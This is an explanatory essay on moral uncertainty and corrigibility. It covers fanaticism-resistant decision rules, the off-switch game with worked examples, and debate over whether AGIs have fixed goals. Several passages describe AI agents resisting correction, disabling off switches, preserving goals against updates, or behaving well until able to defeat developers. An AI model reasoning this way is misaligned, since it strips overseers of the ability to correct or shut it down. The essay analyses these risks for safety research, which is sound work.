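Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to search only one of two rooms. It can see someone who has collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left has four residents, but there is only an even chance that they are at home. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left room, where it would save two people on average, and 1 per cent credence in a theory on which it has an almost absolute duty to save the person it can see.

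| | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty theory (0.01) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

If the robot averages, it goes right, because the duty theory's numbers are so much larger. Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k-fanatical* if, for any starting set of theories and actions, we can add theories with a total credence of k or less that then determine the ranking. They consider values of k below one half.

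| Rule | What the robot compares | Robot's choice | k-fanatical for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | the average over all theories | right | every k |
| Maximin | the lowest number on any theory | right | every k |
| Trimmed mean, dropping up to 10 per cent of credence at each end | the average over the remaining theories | left | every k above 0.1 |
| Median | the middle number, weighted by credence | left | no k |

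The median avoids this kind of fanaticism completely, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once a theory has more than half of the agent's credence, the agent ignores all the others, whatever is at stake. For example, someone with 51 per cent credence that fish have no moral importance would give no weight to their 49 per cent credence that killing fish is seriously wrong. The agent also violates the Pareto assumption. An agent that is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism will be indifferent between an equal and an unequal distribution of the same total, even though equality is better on the only theory that distinguishes them. Szabo and colleagues think the best rule is probably a compromise with a moderate amount of trimming.

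The median can also lead an agent to undo its own choices. Suppose it gives equal credence to three theories and has to choose between a sure option and a coin toss.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result if heads | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result if tails | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss (expected values) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The agent prefers the coin toss to the sure option, but once the coin has landed, it prefers the sure option whichever side came up. The agent might therefore pay to take the toss, then pay again to switch back to the sure option. These preferences violate the independence axiom, and a trimmed mean that drops one theory at each end has the same defect.

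The agent could instead act on the outcome of an imagined negotiation. In the *parliamentary approach*, developed by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what the agent should do. The result depends on the rules of negotiation. One standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains. To give theories with more credence more influence, we can raise each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in it.

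Suppose the agent with 99 per cent credence in the bounded theory can choose between 100 years for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of vastly more, and gets nothing if there is no deal. If it can also choose at random, then under Nash's rule it takes the gamble with a probability of at most about 1 per cent, however large the prize. Enlarging an already huge prize multiplies the second theory's gain by nearly the same factor under every deal that gives the gamble a non-negligible chance of being chosen, so it hardly affects which deal is best. But if the agent has to choose one option outright, the same rule selects the gamble once the prize exceeds about 10^572 years. Bargaining therefore protects the agent only when the two theories can compromise. The agent also has to prefer a random choice to either of the two options, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

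### The off-switch game

Doubt has a more desirable effect on how an agent responds to correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0.

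Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which it is. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it asks, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot gains 4 by asking, which is the expected loss she prevents. It has no incentive to disable its off switch, because it expects her to use the switch only when the act is bad.

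If the robot already knows that the act is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts immediately or asks first. It then has no reason to ask, and if asking takes time or trouble, it has a reason not to.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the act is good with probability p and the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Acting has an expected utility of 20p − 10, and asking has an expected utility of 10p − 10e. Asking is therefore better than acting exactly when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted without asking.

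| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is never wrong | Ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure would rather not ask an adviser who errs 5 per cent of the time. This needn't be a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

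They also analyse a more realistic human, who seldom makes mistakes when a lot is at stake. If the robot's belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here r measures how much more readily the human allows an act as its value rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her decision were unrelated to the act's value. The robot waits only if the first term exceeds the second.

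An agent can be certain of its values and still be uncertain about how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a human's utility function exactly might lack some crucial fact that she has. The man building his garden wall may know precisely what he wants and still be wrong about whether the wall will stand. He doesn't need advice about what to want, but the surveyor's warning gives him as good a reason to stop as it would give anyone else.

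### When the agent has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's incentive to wait falls to zero as its uncertainty about what people want falls to zero. A critic can therefore object that uncertainty only postpones the problem, because the robot lets people correct it while it is learning what they want and stops letting them once it has finished learning.

The robot can lose its reason to ask even while it is still uncertain, because that reason depends on the human knowing something it doesn't. Suppose it has learned everything it can from her and still thinks the act has a 0.6 chance of being good. She now says yes with the same probability q whether the act is good or bad, so asking has an expected utility of 2q, which is never more than the 2 it expects from acting at once.

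The robot may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and call this an important limitation. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to act.

A robot that is certain about what people want still needs correction if it has learned the wrong thing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Ryan Carey's point that a robot with mistaken starting assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this. For example, a household robot that assigns zero probability to people valuing privacy can't learn from their behaviour that they do. When the family objects to its cameras, the robot will conclude that they are confused. Further objections will only convince it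 that they are very confused, so it will end up certain of a mistaken view and refuse correction.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two more reasons why an artificial agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. An agent with unbounded utility may not want even free information. Lin, for example, paid $50 to avoid hearing what her St Petersburg ticket was worth.

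An agent can also have a good reason not to ask even when the human never makes a mistake. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a program that is equally likely to work only on the old system or only on the new one, and only the assistant knows which. To put numbers on the example, suppose that deleting the files has a utility of 3, running a program for the old system on the new one has a utility of -1, and running a program for the new system on the old one has a utility of -5.

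If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which program it has. She says yes only if her system is new, and the expected utility is 0.5. The assistant does better if it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. When it asks, she can infer that it has the new program, and she says yes only if that program will work. The expected utility rises to 1.25. They both want exactly the same thing, and she would prefer the assistant to follow this policy. So not asking doesn't by itself show that an agent is fanatical.

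Designers can't solve the problem just by keeping a robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is ineffective if it has too little confidence in its own evaluations and hard to correct if it has too much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to keep asking, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

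### Valuing correction for its own sake

An agent that is certain of its values can still have reasons to accept correction. Suppose the builder would gain 100 units of utility from finishing the garden wall, but he respects the council and would lose 1,000 by building against its orders. When the council orders him to stop, stopping has a utility of 0 and carrying on has a utility of −900, so he stops. He can be completely certain of his utility function throughout, and it need never change.

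This function has a loophole. If the builder minds disobeying only orders he has received, he will avoid the postman bringing the order, if he can, and finish the wall. Rewarding obedience would create the opposite problem. If stopping on request were worth 200, he would try to provoke a request. Nate Soares and colleagues ran into similar problems when they tried to modify a utility function so that an agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

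In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes an agent with several values in strict order of priority. Its ordinary task comes last, after values such as obeying commands, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth. Truth-telling is included partly to stop the agent from tricking people into switching it off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this agent doesn't have to be uncertain about anyone's preferences, so learning more doesn't remove its reason to defer.

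A strict order of priority violates continuity and can have odd results. An agent that gave strict priority to keeping its switch available might spend all its time guarding the switch against increasingly unlikely accidents, like the father who could never drive his daughter to a party. The builder's finite penalty avoids this, but it also lets him risk disobeying the council. If he has to build the wall before the council's letter arrives or not at all, he will build it whenever he thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the letter forbids it.

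An agent that accepts correction also isn't necessarily good. Nayebi shows that responsiveness to human control and net benefit to humans are logically independent. A robot that obeys a cruel owner accepts correction but does harm, and a robot could improve everyone's life while ignoring all instructions.

The builder stopped pursuing his goal, which is different from changing it. Suppose a botanist cares only about saving orchids. She expects to save 50 orchid species if she keeps this goal and 5 if she comes to care about ferns instead. If someone offers her a pill that would make this change, she will refuse it, because she judges the pill by how many orchid species she would save after taking it. Agents with most other goals have a similar reason to keep them.

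But this reason depends on what the goal is. If the botanist also wants her interests to develop as she learns more, she may welcome a lecture course on ferns, even if she suspects it will change her mind. An agent can also know its goal completely and still be able to revise it. A woman of 25 may know exactly how much of her career she would give up to have children, expect to feel differently at 35, and see no need to prevent the change.

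An agent with a fully specified utility function has a permanent goal by definition, but that goal can leave nearly everything else open to correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns about from human behaviour. The robot's basic goal never changes, but what it does depends entirely on what people turn out to want.

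### Must artificial agents have fixed goals?

People who write about the dangers of AI often assume that an advanced system would have a single, fixed goal. In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why they assume this. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) The essay describes a "wrapper structure", in which a fixed goal sits outside all of an agent's abilities and controls how the agent uses them, and nothing inside can change the goal.

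Humans don't have this structure. They can make long and complicated plans without one goal behind all of them, and they often welcome changes in what they want. They also became far more capable than other apes without this structure. Nostalgebraist grants that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but argues that this doesn't explain why an agent would acquire a wrapper. The question matters because an agent without a wrapper might have moral doubts, and people might be able to persuade it.

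nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, illustrates the difference with a child who loves spaceships at eight, aerospace engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. An agent with a wrapper would use the abilities of the thirty-year-old to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

One reply is that goals may start out unstable and settle over time. If a woman turned into a werewolf at every full moon, she would have a reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf would have a reason to escape. They might eventually agree on a permanent compromise, because both would lose by fighting. Similarly, an agent with changing goals can see at any moment that it would achieve more of its present goals if they stopped changing.

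This reply is convincing for goals that conflict as sharply as Alice's and the werewolf's. It is less convincing for the child who loves spaceships, since someone who approves of growing up has no reason to keep the goals she had at eight. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's first essay expects any pull towards a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards goals that humans specify, and adds that the same argument would imply that humans are automatically strategic, which they aren't. The threat of exploitation also does little to support the reply if Bales is right that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems.

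Another argument against expecting "fanatical maximisers" is that developers try many versions of an AI system and discard those that cause trouble. A system that would do anything for its goal is likely to cause trouble long before it is powerful enough to get away with it. Suppose a factory plans to update its paint-making system to make blue paint instead of red. If the system cares only about red paint, it has to resist now or lose everything it values, and the factory will probably catch it. A more flexible system accepts the update and stays in use. *The Veto Variable* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the related idea that training could plausibly make deference a stable trait by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

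But developers can select only for behaviour they can observe. If a system with a fixed goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating its developers today and a one-in-ten chance next year, it has a reason to behave well until then. The paint factory can expose such a system only because the update would destroy its goal before its chances improved. The argument also assumes that systems become more capable gradually, so that the first rebellions fail, and that people punish destructive behaviour. A government that trained a system to win wars might reward it for being ruthless.

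Other critics of nostalgebraist think the danger doesn't depend on fixed goals, because an agent whose goals keep changing will still find money and power useful for almost any of them. Such an agent could do great harm while pursuing its current goal, but people would have some chance of talking it out of that goal.
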